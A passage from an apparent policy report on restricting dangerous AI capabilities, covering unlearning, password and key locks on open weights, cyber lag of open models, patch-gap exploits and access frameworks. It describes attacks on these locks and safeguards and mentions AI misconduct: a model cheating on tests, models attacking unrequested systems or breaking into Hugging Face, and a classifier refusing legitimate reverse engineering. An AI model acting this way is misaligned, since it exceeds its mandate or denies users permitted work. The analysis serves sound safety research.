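| WMDP-Cyber, after removing cybersecurity | 46.5% | 28.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), same models | 81.4% | 80.7% |

Most of the general-knowledge loss in the biology models was in biology and health subjects, so a medical student would notice it more than an accountant. The cybersecurity result, which looks surprisingly good for a field that is hard to filter, comes from WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test. A model can fail that test and still find a flaw by reading code. None of the main tests measured programming or hacking.

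Jin and colleagues also report that the removal survives later fine-tuning. After 250 million tokens, REX's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the score of a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The comparison favours REX because the researchers fine-tuned it with the added experts still attached, so these could learn the biology, and deleted them afterwards. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. The test shows that a developer can keep improving its model before release, but not that the published weights would resist an attacker. Even with this advantage, the score of another model, Intern-S2, rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

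Once the parameters are deleted from the public file, nobody can switch them back on with a stolen password. The developer still has to protect the complete version, which is easiest if it stays on the developer's own servers.

### Passwords in the prompt

A lock would let the developer publish the same file for everybody. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Their default password was an innocuous sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Such locks are weak because the model keeps the full capability, and fine-tuning on a few demonstrations can bring it out without the password.

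### How Tiered Language Models work

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, lock a capability through the arrangement of the model's weights. The secret key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges two attention heads or two neurons from different layers. The swaps move about 5% of the parameters without changing their values. For the larger of the two models trained in the paper, the key consists of five attention-head swaps and 2,742 neuron swaps.

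The model as published is the public version, which anyone can download and run. An approved user first applies the swaps, which reorder the same weights into the restricted version.

Rearranging a normal model damages it. When the researchers applied random swaps to 5% of Qwen-3-8B, a finished open-weight model, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore had to train their own models, in two stages, to work in both arrangements.

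The first stage is joint pretraining, in which both versions learn to predict the same public text. Training updates the movable 5% of parameters using only the restricted version's errors, and the other 95% using both versions' errors, weighted equally. Because training never adjusts the movable parameters to reduce the public version's errors, that version learns to rely on the rest, and later changes to the movable parameters affect it less.

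The second stage adds the private capability. The researchers freeze the 95% and fine-tune only the movable parameters, S, on private data with the key applied. The public version contains those parameters too, in other positions, so this training could still disturb it. The researchers therefore minimise a sum of two terms:

L(S) = L_private(S) + β × R(S)

- **L_private(S)** is the restricted version's average error on the private data. For each token it equals −log p, where p is the probability that the restricted version gave to the correct next token. It falls as that version learns the private material.
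- **R(S)** measures how far the public version has drifted. On public text, it compares the probabilities that this version gave to every possible next token before fine-tuning with those it gives now. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_before / p_now), weighted by p_before. It is zero if nothing has changed.
- **β** sets how much drift counts against new learning. The researchers used 0.1. A higher value protects the public version better but slows the restricted version's progress.

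They also added a small penalty to stop the movable parameters from growing too large. The objective does not directly prevent the public version from picking up the private capability, because R(S) measures only that version's behaviour on public text. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the capability leaks.

### Spanish, instructions and invented biographies

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters on English web text. Models of this size can't do anything dangerous, so the researchers locked three harmless capabilities instead.

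| Locked capability | Model | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 650 million | Steady improvement | No improvement |
| Following instructions | 650 million | Win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% | Win rate fell to about 15% |
| Facts from 400 invented biographies | 180 million | Recalled all of them | Recalled none |

The two final win rates add up to about 100%, which suggests that the judge, another language model, compared the two versions directly. If so, the restricted version followed instructions much better than the public one, but not necessarily well. The biographies give the clearest result because an answer such as a person's exact salary is either right or wrong.

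Joint pretraining roughly doubles the computation if both versions train at every step. When the restricted version trained only at every twentieth step, the extra computation fell to about 5%, and that version was still nearly as good. The public version needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality. If both figures apply, the total overhead is about 11%, far less than training a second model.

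The researchers also built a model with three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish. Its tiers are cumulative, so a user cleared for Spanish also gets German and Turkish. Cumulative tiers would be a poor way to separate biology from cybersecurity, but GRAM's modules could separate them.

### What the attacks tested

In the first attack, an attacker who has half of the 400 biographies but not the key fine-tunes the public version on that half to recover the rest. After 100 passes through the data, the model still recalled none of the held-out facts. The attack would probably have worked on a password-locked model.

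However, the invented facts are unrelated, so learning one person's hobby gives no clue to another's. Facts in real virology are more connected, and training on some of them might help an attacker recover the rest. The public version also learned the first 200 biographies about as fast as a model that had never seen any. Although a lock can hide the restricted version's knowledge, it doesn't stop anyone from training the public version on the same subject from other sources.

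In the second attack, the attacker knows part of the key. The researchers applied random subsets of the correct swaps, with 100 trials for each subset size. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply. This makes the key hard to guess piece by piece, because a partly correct guess produces hardly any more correct answers than a wrong one. An attacker might still find a more sensitive signal, such as a slight change in how well the model predicts ordinary English.

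The third attack aimed to find the movable parameters. Private fine-tuning tends to leave them smaller than their neighbours, and a simple ranking by size identified them with an F1 score of about 54%. F1 combines the share of movable parameters found with the share of guesses that were right, and a perfect score is 100%. The attacker in this test already knew how many parameters the key moved. Finding them doesn't reveal which ones to swap with each other, but it leaves far fewer possibilities to search.

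El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge most of the gaps in their evidence. Their larger model is tiny by current standards, and a bigger one may leak in ways that theirs did not. Reciting invented salaries is very different from troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, which draws on knowledge and reasoning from all over the network. They did not search systematically for the key or analyze the model's internal activity, and they do not prove cryptographically that the key is hard to recover. The enormous number of possible keys proves little by itself, since an attacker can study the published weights for clues indefinitely.

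### If the key leaks

With the best possible encoding, the key for the larger model would take up about 13 kilobytes, and a key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up about 266 kilobytes. A developer could easily send a file that small to a hospital, which could then run the restricted version on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, but an employee could copy the key just as easily.

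El Feghali and colleagues say that real use would require careful key management, but they don't describe a way to cancel a key. The design implies that there isn't one, though this is an untested inference. Every downloaded copy has the same weights and opens with the same key. If one approved user leaks the key, anyone who has the model can unlock it, and the developer can't change the lock on copies people have already downloaded. The developer could publish a new model with a new key, but the old key would still unlock the old model. For the same reason, it couldn't withdraw access from a scientist who had changed jobs or come under suspicion. Since all approved users would hold the same key, a leaked key wouldn't show who had leaked it.

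## How long a restriction lasts when rivals publish weights

A developer that vets its users, filters its training data and keeps its keys secret can still lose most of the benefit when another company publishes an equally capable model without restrictions. The value of a domain-specific restriction depends on how soon that happens and what defenders do in the meantime.

### Judging a release by what it adds

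In 2019 OpenAI defended the later GPT-2 releases partly on the ground that others could already build a model as good. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this kind of marginal-risk argument into a procedure for judging an open release. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists its six steps:

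1. Specify the threat, such as who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist against it.
4. Present evidence of how much risk the published weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues looked at several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that existing research couldn't show how much risk open models added. They also found that people who disagreed had often studied different steps in assessing that risk. One researcher might show that a model explains how to make a toxin, while another shows that a textbook does too. The models of early 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the paper's conclusion is more dated than its step-by-step method for assessing risk.

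Likewise, a restriction prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't do with something else. The security company Irregular tried Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model refused none and completed three at least once. If Claude Fable refuses to help with an attack like those three, the attacker can download GLM-5.3 instead. The refusal still matters for attacks that Fable could complete and GLM-5.3 can't.

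Defences also change while a restriction is in force. An attack that open models first make possible in December should do less damage if defenders have been preparing for it since April.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

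Individual scores on the index are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in April, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of GPT-5, from the previous August, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi. An average over several models is more reliable. But the index measures general ability, so it can't show how far open models trail in hacking or virology.

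The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cybersecurity separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used two kinds of test:

- **Short tasks.** Models had five attempts at each of 70 tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.
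- **Long attacks.** In the main example, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been a leading model at hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the headline range.

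The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI also did little to optimize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated their abilities. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, which suggests that the gap had narrowed.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. An attacker who needs only last winter's level of ability may pay much less for it.

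Later figures look larger, partly because of how researchers count. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), but warns that some scores come from only a few tests. Lee and Barry counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already public. On 14 August, Axios reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners access (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). If Z.ai kept to that schedule, GLM-5.3 was only about five months behind when it came out.

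Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open models trail closed ones, both at release and at a later date. For each open model, he counts back to the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind at its release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A programme such as Glasswing gives defenders a model before the public gets it, so their head start can be longer than a lag counted from public releases.

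All these measures rely on past data, and they may be a poor guide to an unusually large advance. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. In mid-October, six months after Glasswing began, the best open model still scored 5 points below Mythos Preview on the cybersecurity index.

The lag also depends on the task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test by A Security, an Israeli company, on web applications it had built with planted flaws. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Claude models. Open models seem to trail further at exploiting flaws. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart found Kimi K3 well behind the leading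 US models on ExploitBench. A restriction on finding flaws may therefore stop being effective sooner than one on exploiting them.

Memorisation can distort these comparisons. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so it isn't clear whether memorisation makes the lag look shorter or longer.

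### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a new model on a hosted model's answers, can shorten the lag. A domain restriction gives some protection, because a rival can't collect exploits from Fable as training examples if a classifier stops Fable from writing them. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much worse at exploitation than the American models. That would make sense if Moonshot trained it on answers that those models are allowed to give, but there is little public evidence for this.

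The protection is incomplete because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which a rival can copy from permitted answers. The rival can then train its model in the remaining hacking skills itself. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios. A dishonest partner with trusted access could also collect the restricted answers, though the provider has fewer such accounts to watch.

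Developers have limited legal protection against distillation. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, so developers treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. In July the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and hinted at sanctions or a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, though neither measure would recall weights that people had already downloaded.

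### What a few months could buy

Suppose defenders with early access to a restricted model fix a hypothetical 20% of the remaining flaws each month. After one month 80% of the flaws remain, and after two months 64% remain, so the share fixed after *t* months is 1 − 0.8^*t*. The table also shows two slower rates.

| Hypothetical share fixed each month | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 7 months |
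|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 30% |
| 10% | 34% | 52% |
| 20% | 59% | 79% |

The rate at which defenders fix problems matters more than the difference between the two lags. Defenders who fix 20% a month get more done in four months than those who fix 10% a month do in seven. At the fastest rate, defenders would fix about 11% during Z.ai's two-week delay.

A fix protects people only after they install it. If every fix took a month to reach users, the shares at the fastest rate would fall to 49% after four months and 74% after seven.

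These shares are hard to convert into a reduction in risk, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If different AI models tend to find the same flaws, defenders will already have fixed many of those that an equally capable open model would find first, and the delay is worth more than the table suggests. If attackers find different flaws, the remaining 21% could be enough for an attack. Programmers also keep introducing flaws in new code.

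### How fast defenders fix flaws

The best evidence on real patching comes from Mozilla's work on Firefox. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, after gaining access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, or roughly 30 a month. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the recent change mainly to more capable models and better techniques for directing them and filtering out false reports.

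Restricted access accounted for only part of this improvement. In February, Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, to find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. But the much larger total in April suggests that the stronger model helped considerably.

These counts can't confirm a rate such as 20% a month, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. OpenAI later found another 81 in Firefox, so Mozilla had either missed many in the spring or added new ones since. The same problem applies to the thousands of flaws Anthropic reported at the start of Glasswing. Someone still has to confirm each one, write a fix and get it to users.

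Firefox is also a favourable case because Mozilla has a dedicated security team and can send an update to hundreds of millions of people. A small company that sells software to hospitals may have neither the staff to handle hundreds of reports nor a quick way to update its customers' machines.

Fixing a flaw can create a temporary danger, because the change to the code shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 some fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack required only one click from the victim.

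The restricted models can also turn patches into exploits. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also produced eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, working from 21 Windows kernel patches without the source code. If a head start produces many more patches, people who install them quickly become safer, but attackers get many more clues about how to attack people who install them late.

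### Why delay buys something different in biology

In software, each fix works on its own, so defenders gain something from every extra month. Most defences against a pandemic are slower to build and less useful when half finished.

A four-month head start can't produce a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet, because vaccine makers need to know the pathogen first. Researchers could use the time for general work, such as testing vaccine designs for whole families of viruses or arranging factory capacity, but most of this takes years.

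Detection has a similar problem. A network that looks for unfamiliar viruses in sewage needs sampling sites, laboratories and trained staff. If it takes two years to build, it may offer little protection four months into the work.

Screening DNA orders is the closest equivalent to a software patch, because a manufacturer can update its screening software and check every later order with it. But a customer rejected by one manufacturer can try another that doesn't screen. Much of the benefit comes only when nearly all manufacturers screen, which may require new laws.

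Even if defenders don't use the time to prepare, a delay reduces the number of months attackers have the capability. This could matter a great deal in biology, where a single attack could kill very large numbers of people. But the benefit is small if the knowledge then stays public for decades and defences haven't improved. The physical work of making a biological weapon also adds some delay.

It is also harder to tell when a biology restriction has stopped working. AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other fields. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated the general lag at four to eight months and found that leading models already outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. If biology followed the general lag, open models would have reached that level by August 2026, and only newer abilities would still be worth withholding.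 The lag in biology could be longer if open-weight developers filtered their biology data thoroughly.

### Useful time or a burden on honest users

People who support restrictions think even a short delay is worth having. AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is more optimistic, saying "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." The blogger jyn credits Glasswing and Daybreak with fixing flaws before the same capability became openly available, but is alarmed that anyone with modest savings can now run a small version of GLM-5.3 day and night.

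Critics answer that restrictions mainly hinder people who follow the rules. Claude refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July attack because its safeguards misclassified reverse engineering as an attempted exploit, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That month, more than 70 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

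The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Each side is right about a different period. Before an open model catches up, a restriction denies attackers a capability they can't get elsewhere, and defenders with early access can use the time to prepare. Afterwards, capable attackers can use the open model, while security researchers without approval still get weaker answers from the hosted one. The restriction then mainly stops people who lack the skill or patience to run an open model, and some of them could use one through another company's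 website.

The case for relaxing a restriction is strongest for tasks that open models already do well. Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws but not write exploits, which roughly matched the open models' better results at finding flaws than at writing exploits. A developer can't be sure when a rival has caught up, because the available measures differ by months and some depend on only a few tests. If it relaxes the restriction too early, attackers get the capability sooner, and rivals can collect the model's answers and use them to copy the capability.

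## The arrangements compared, and the dispute over who should decide

How a developer releases a model determines whether it can later tighten a restriction that it relaxed too early. The table compares the main arrangements, from fully closed to fully open release.

| Arrangement | What the developer restricts | Who gets access | Can it withdraw access? | What outsiders can inspect | Who bears the cost | Main way it fails |
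|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The whole model | Its own staff | Yes | Whatever the developer reports | Everyone who could have used the model | Theft, or harm during internal use |
| Selected partners only (Project Glasswing in April) | The whole model | Organisations it chooses | Yes | Partners can query the model | Everyone outside the programme | Most defenders go without |
| Public hosted model with domain safeguards (Claude Fable 5) | Requests in a few domains | Everyone, outside those domains | Yes | Answers, but not weights | Specialists, through false positives | Jailbreaks |
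| Hosted tiers for verified users (Mythos 5, Daybreak, GPT-Rosalind) | Advanced use in one domain | Approved people and organisations | Yes | Members can query less restricted models | Applicants, and the provider that vets them | A malicious insider, or a model that exceeds its task |
| Managed access to biological tools | Downloads of riskier tools, sometimes API use too | Users who pass checks matched to the risk | From the API, but not from downloaded copies | Approved downloaders can inspect the weights | The host, and scientists it turns away | A leaked copy |
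| Open weights trained on filtered data (*Deep Ignorance*, Evo 2) | Knowledge of one domain | Everyone | No | The weights, but not always the removed data | Legitimate researchers in that domain | Retraining, or a prompt that supplies the missing facts |
| Open weights with one part deleted (GRAM) | The parameters that hold one domain | Everyone gets the reduced version, approved users the full one | Only from a hosted full version | The reduced version's weights | The developer, through more complicated training | Retraining, or theft of the full version |
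| Open weights with one part locked (Tiered Language Models) | A capability inside the published file | Everyone gets the file, approved users the key | No | All the weights, but not the key | The developer, through longer training | A leaked key |
| Fully open | Nothing | Everyone | No | Everything, including the training data | Victims of misuse | Misuse that the developer can't stop |

A developer that hosts a model can correct its mistakes. Anthropic retrained one of Fable 5's classifiers after the Amazon researchers got past it, and loosened another after biologists complained. But users of a hosted model depend on a company that can change its rules or prices and must obey its government, as Fable 5's customers found in June.

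Restrictions built into published weights work without a host. A hospital could run a filtered model on its own computers for twenty years, and no outsider could switch it off. But if the filter had missed something important, there would be no way to fix every copy.

The arrangements also burden different people. Closed release affects everyone who might have used the model, while a domain restriction mostly affects specialists. With open release, the people most at risk are those an attacker might harm, many of whom have never used the model. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a developer was right to publish its weights.

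Developers can combine these arrangements. They could filter the training data of a hosted model, or publish weights with the virology part deleted and host the complete version for vaccine laboratories. None of this stops a rival from publishing an unrestricted model of equal ability.

### Testing the case for open release

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models but accept that open weights have benefits. Outsiders can audit the model and repeat experiments on it. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. Society also depends less on a few providers.

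The cases support the argument about scrutiny, although outsiders can learn a lot about a hosted model by sending it prompts, as SecureBio did with BioTIER. Anthropic chose the companies that tested Fable 5.1's safeguards, whereas anyone can attack the *Deep Ignorance* models. Outsiders also can't easily find out what a hosted model would do without its refusals. Toh and Jain would give auditors special access to restricted models, which could close much of this gap if the developer didn't choose the auditors.

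Open weights have a clearer advantage for reproducible science, because a downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far more of BioTIER's dangerous and dual-use prompts in July than in May, so a scientist who had used it in May might not have been able to repeat the work in July.

The privacy argument also has support. Anthropic decides which customers are exempt from its 30-day storage rule, but someone who runs a model on their own computers doesn't need an exemption.

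Open release also limits how much power a few companies and governments have over others. In *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026), John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, warns of a future in which a few people control a powerful technology "without democratic transparency and accountability". The US government's June order made this worry more concrete, since a downloaded model would have kept working.

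Even so, open weights spread power less evenly than the argument suggests. Only a few organisations can train the largest models, and people who use open models still depend on them to publish the next one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports doubts about whether the Chinese government will keep allowing companies to publish their best models.

They also found few studies of the economic benefits. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. People clearly wanted these models, but download counts don't measure how much users gained or show what they would have used instead.

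### Testing the case for holding a model back

Toh and Jain's main argument against publishing frontier weights is that safety tests of the original model provide little evidence about altered versions. After publication, other people retrain the model, merge it with other models or build agents on it. They then share the new versions, which may be untested. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200.

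OpenAI partly answered this objection by attacking gpt-oss before releasing the model, but the company could try only some attacks, and future attackers will have better tools and data.

Özcan and colleagues conclude that developers should not release a model at all if they can't do so safely. They acknowledge that this could eventually leave most of the world without access to some models. Toh and Jain go further and propose a capability limit above which nobody should build or deploy a system, even for approved users.

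Holding back a whole model makes sense when its danger isn't tied to a particular subject, as with GPT-2. It also makes sense when a model attacks systems its user never mentioned, because the problem is how the model pursues a task.

Withholding a model from the public doesn't make it safe inside the company. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased. Early access for outside testers might have revealed this behaviour sooner, but it would also have let more people run a dangerous model.

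### Testing the middle course

Both papers favor an intermediate arrangement for most advanced models, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos supports that view. Within about two months, the company went from withholding a whole model to selling one of the same class with only a few domains restricted. It later blocked fewer legitimate requests and said it had done so without weakening the safeguards.

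This evidence comes from a hosted model. For published weights, the intermediate arrangements are less proven, especially for models as large as the leading ones. They also don't remove the concern about power, because someone has to decide which subjects are dangerous and who deserves an exception.

Some people in the open-source movement argue that openness is binary. Özcan and colleagues cite an article that takes this view, published by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI. The dispute is partly about terminology. A licence that lets only approved virologists use a virology model isn't open source in the traditional sense, but it could still be a good way to share the model.

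### The advice in *Beyond the Binary*

Özcan and her co-authors work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They wrote the paper in July 2025 and posted it as a preprint in February 2026. They begin by arguing that, without a common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. In 2025, for example, Anthropic flagged its hosted model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for weapons, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on a general benchmark. Özcan's team admits that this benchmark didn't measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk tests, so the example is better evidence of inconsistent practice than of danger from R1.

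They advise developers to prepare a staged-release plan before their models become more capable. The stages depend on risk, whereas OpenAI released GPT-2 in order of model size:

- Most models could remain open, provided that they meet current standards for risk assessment.
- If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could offer verified downloads, which only credentialed researchers may have.
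- Other researchers could work with a model in a sandbox, a protected environment that doesn't give them the raw weights.
- If no arrangement is safe enough, the developer should keep the model back.

Verified downloads follow the example of UK Biobank and dbGaP, two collections of health and genetic data that researchers must apply to use. These collections show that an institution can check large numbers of scientists, but the comparison is less reassuring about leaks. For the riskiest models, a sandbox seems better, although it costs more to run and limits what researchers can do.

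The paper leaves the safety thresholds to be set by government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. It recommends that developers present a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about a model's safety to evidence. The paper concedes that the institutes have different priorities and that some may not take on this work. It also doesn't specify which credentials a researcher needs, who checks them, or what happens after a leak. A developer that adopted the paper's principles today would still have to make the hardest decisions itself.

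### Three tiers and four axes

Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation in the United States, want regulators to make those decisions. Their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model sorts AI systems into three tiers.

| Tier | Capability | Who may use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI for Learning | Deliberately limited | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2, AI for Exploration | Substantial, but below the frontier | Researchers, developers and businesses, with more checks as capability rises | Open or restricted |
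| 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI | At or near the frontier | Vetted organisations with an approved purpose | Not public |

A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four axes:

- **Capability (C)**, based on training computation, benchmarks and tests of dangerous abilities.
- **Autonomy (A)**, on a scale from answering single prompts to acquiring resources or changing its own deployment.
- **Domain consequence (D)**, or how much harm the system could do in its field, such as biological design or defence.
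- **Usage and safety (S)**, based on the developer's declared purpose and evidence that the safeguards work.

The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

For example, suppose a small model for teaching programming gets a 1 for capability, for domain, and for usage and safety. If it can also operate for days with authority over outside servers, a regulator might give it a 3 for autonomy. Its tier would then be max{1, 3, 1, 1} = 3. Using the highest score stops a developer from getting a low rating by calling a dangerous system a classroom tool.

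The second formula limits how widely a developer may share a system:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloads. The limit B never rises as capability, autonomy or possible harm increases, and never falls as evidence of safety improves. B reaches zero at the maximum capability that Toh and Jain would allow anyone to deploy.

These formulas make the principle clear, but a regulator couldn't use them to decide a real case because Toh and Jain don't give the benchmark scores that separate the tiers, a method for measuring X, or values for B. The maximum capability comes from a separate proposal by the same foundation. The model also doesn't specify how an applicant could challenge a regulator's decision.

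A larger problem is that Toh and Jain's scheme rates a whole system, while the system's dangers may be confined to a few domains. Fable 5 is a frontier model, so it would probably belong in Tier 3, which admits only vetted organisations. The public would then lose access to it, even for writing or translation. Better safeguards wouldn't restore that access, because they can widen access only within a tier. A regulator could avoid this by rating the model together with its classifiers, but Toh and Jain don't say whether that is allowed.

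Toh and Jain want independent evaluation bodies to certify the tiers and an international standards organisation to coordinate the criteria. This would reduce developers' influence over their own ratings. But Toh and Jain admit that their system would still concentrate capability in fewer hands and that some developers would publish their weights anyway. They expect the system to make the spread of frontier models less frequent and more expensive, but not to stop it.

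### How the US government came to help choose users

Neither proposal is in force. Companies have made most of the decisions about which defenders and scientists qualify, and since June the US government has taken a growing part in those decisions.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and work with the government to select those partners.

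A month of government access could improve the testing, but it could also use up part of the time in which defenders are ahead of attackers. If open models take four months to catch up, a 30-day delay for the partners would shorten their head start by about a quarter. The loss would be smaller if the government tested the model while the developer was still preparing it for release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, points out that the voluntary framework won't cover developers who decline to take part. The framework also classifies models by cybersecurity ability, so it might not cover a model that is dangerous only in biology.

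The government's actions soon went beyond what the order described. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the Commerce Department's June directive to Anthropic the first major use of export-control law directly against AI models. When the department lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future model releases and to report malicious activity.

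Lutnick also said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Gokkoyun (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The executive order says its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Export controls rest on other legal powers, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict in law. But a company reading both would have trouble telling whether it needs approval.

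In late June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it didn't want this to become normal. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that Sam Altman supported safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

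In July, CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models. According to reporter.gr's Greek account of the report, *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a White House official replied that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models. Both descriptions may be partly accurate. OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but it had just watched Anthropic lose two models.

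### Secret criteria and missing appeals

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still unavailable. He found it unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

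The secrecy makes it hard for companies to apply. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes strong demand to become a trusted partner and widespread confusion about the programme. The technical tests have to stay partly secret, because a developer that knew them in advance could train a model to pass. There is much less reason to hide the qualifications that a hospital or bank needs.

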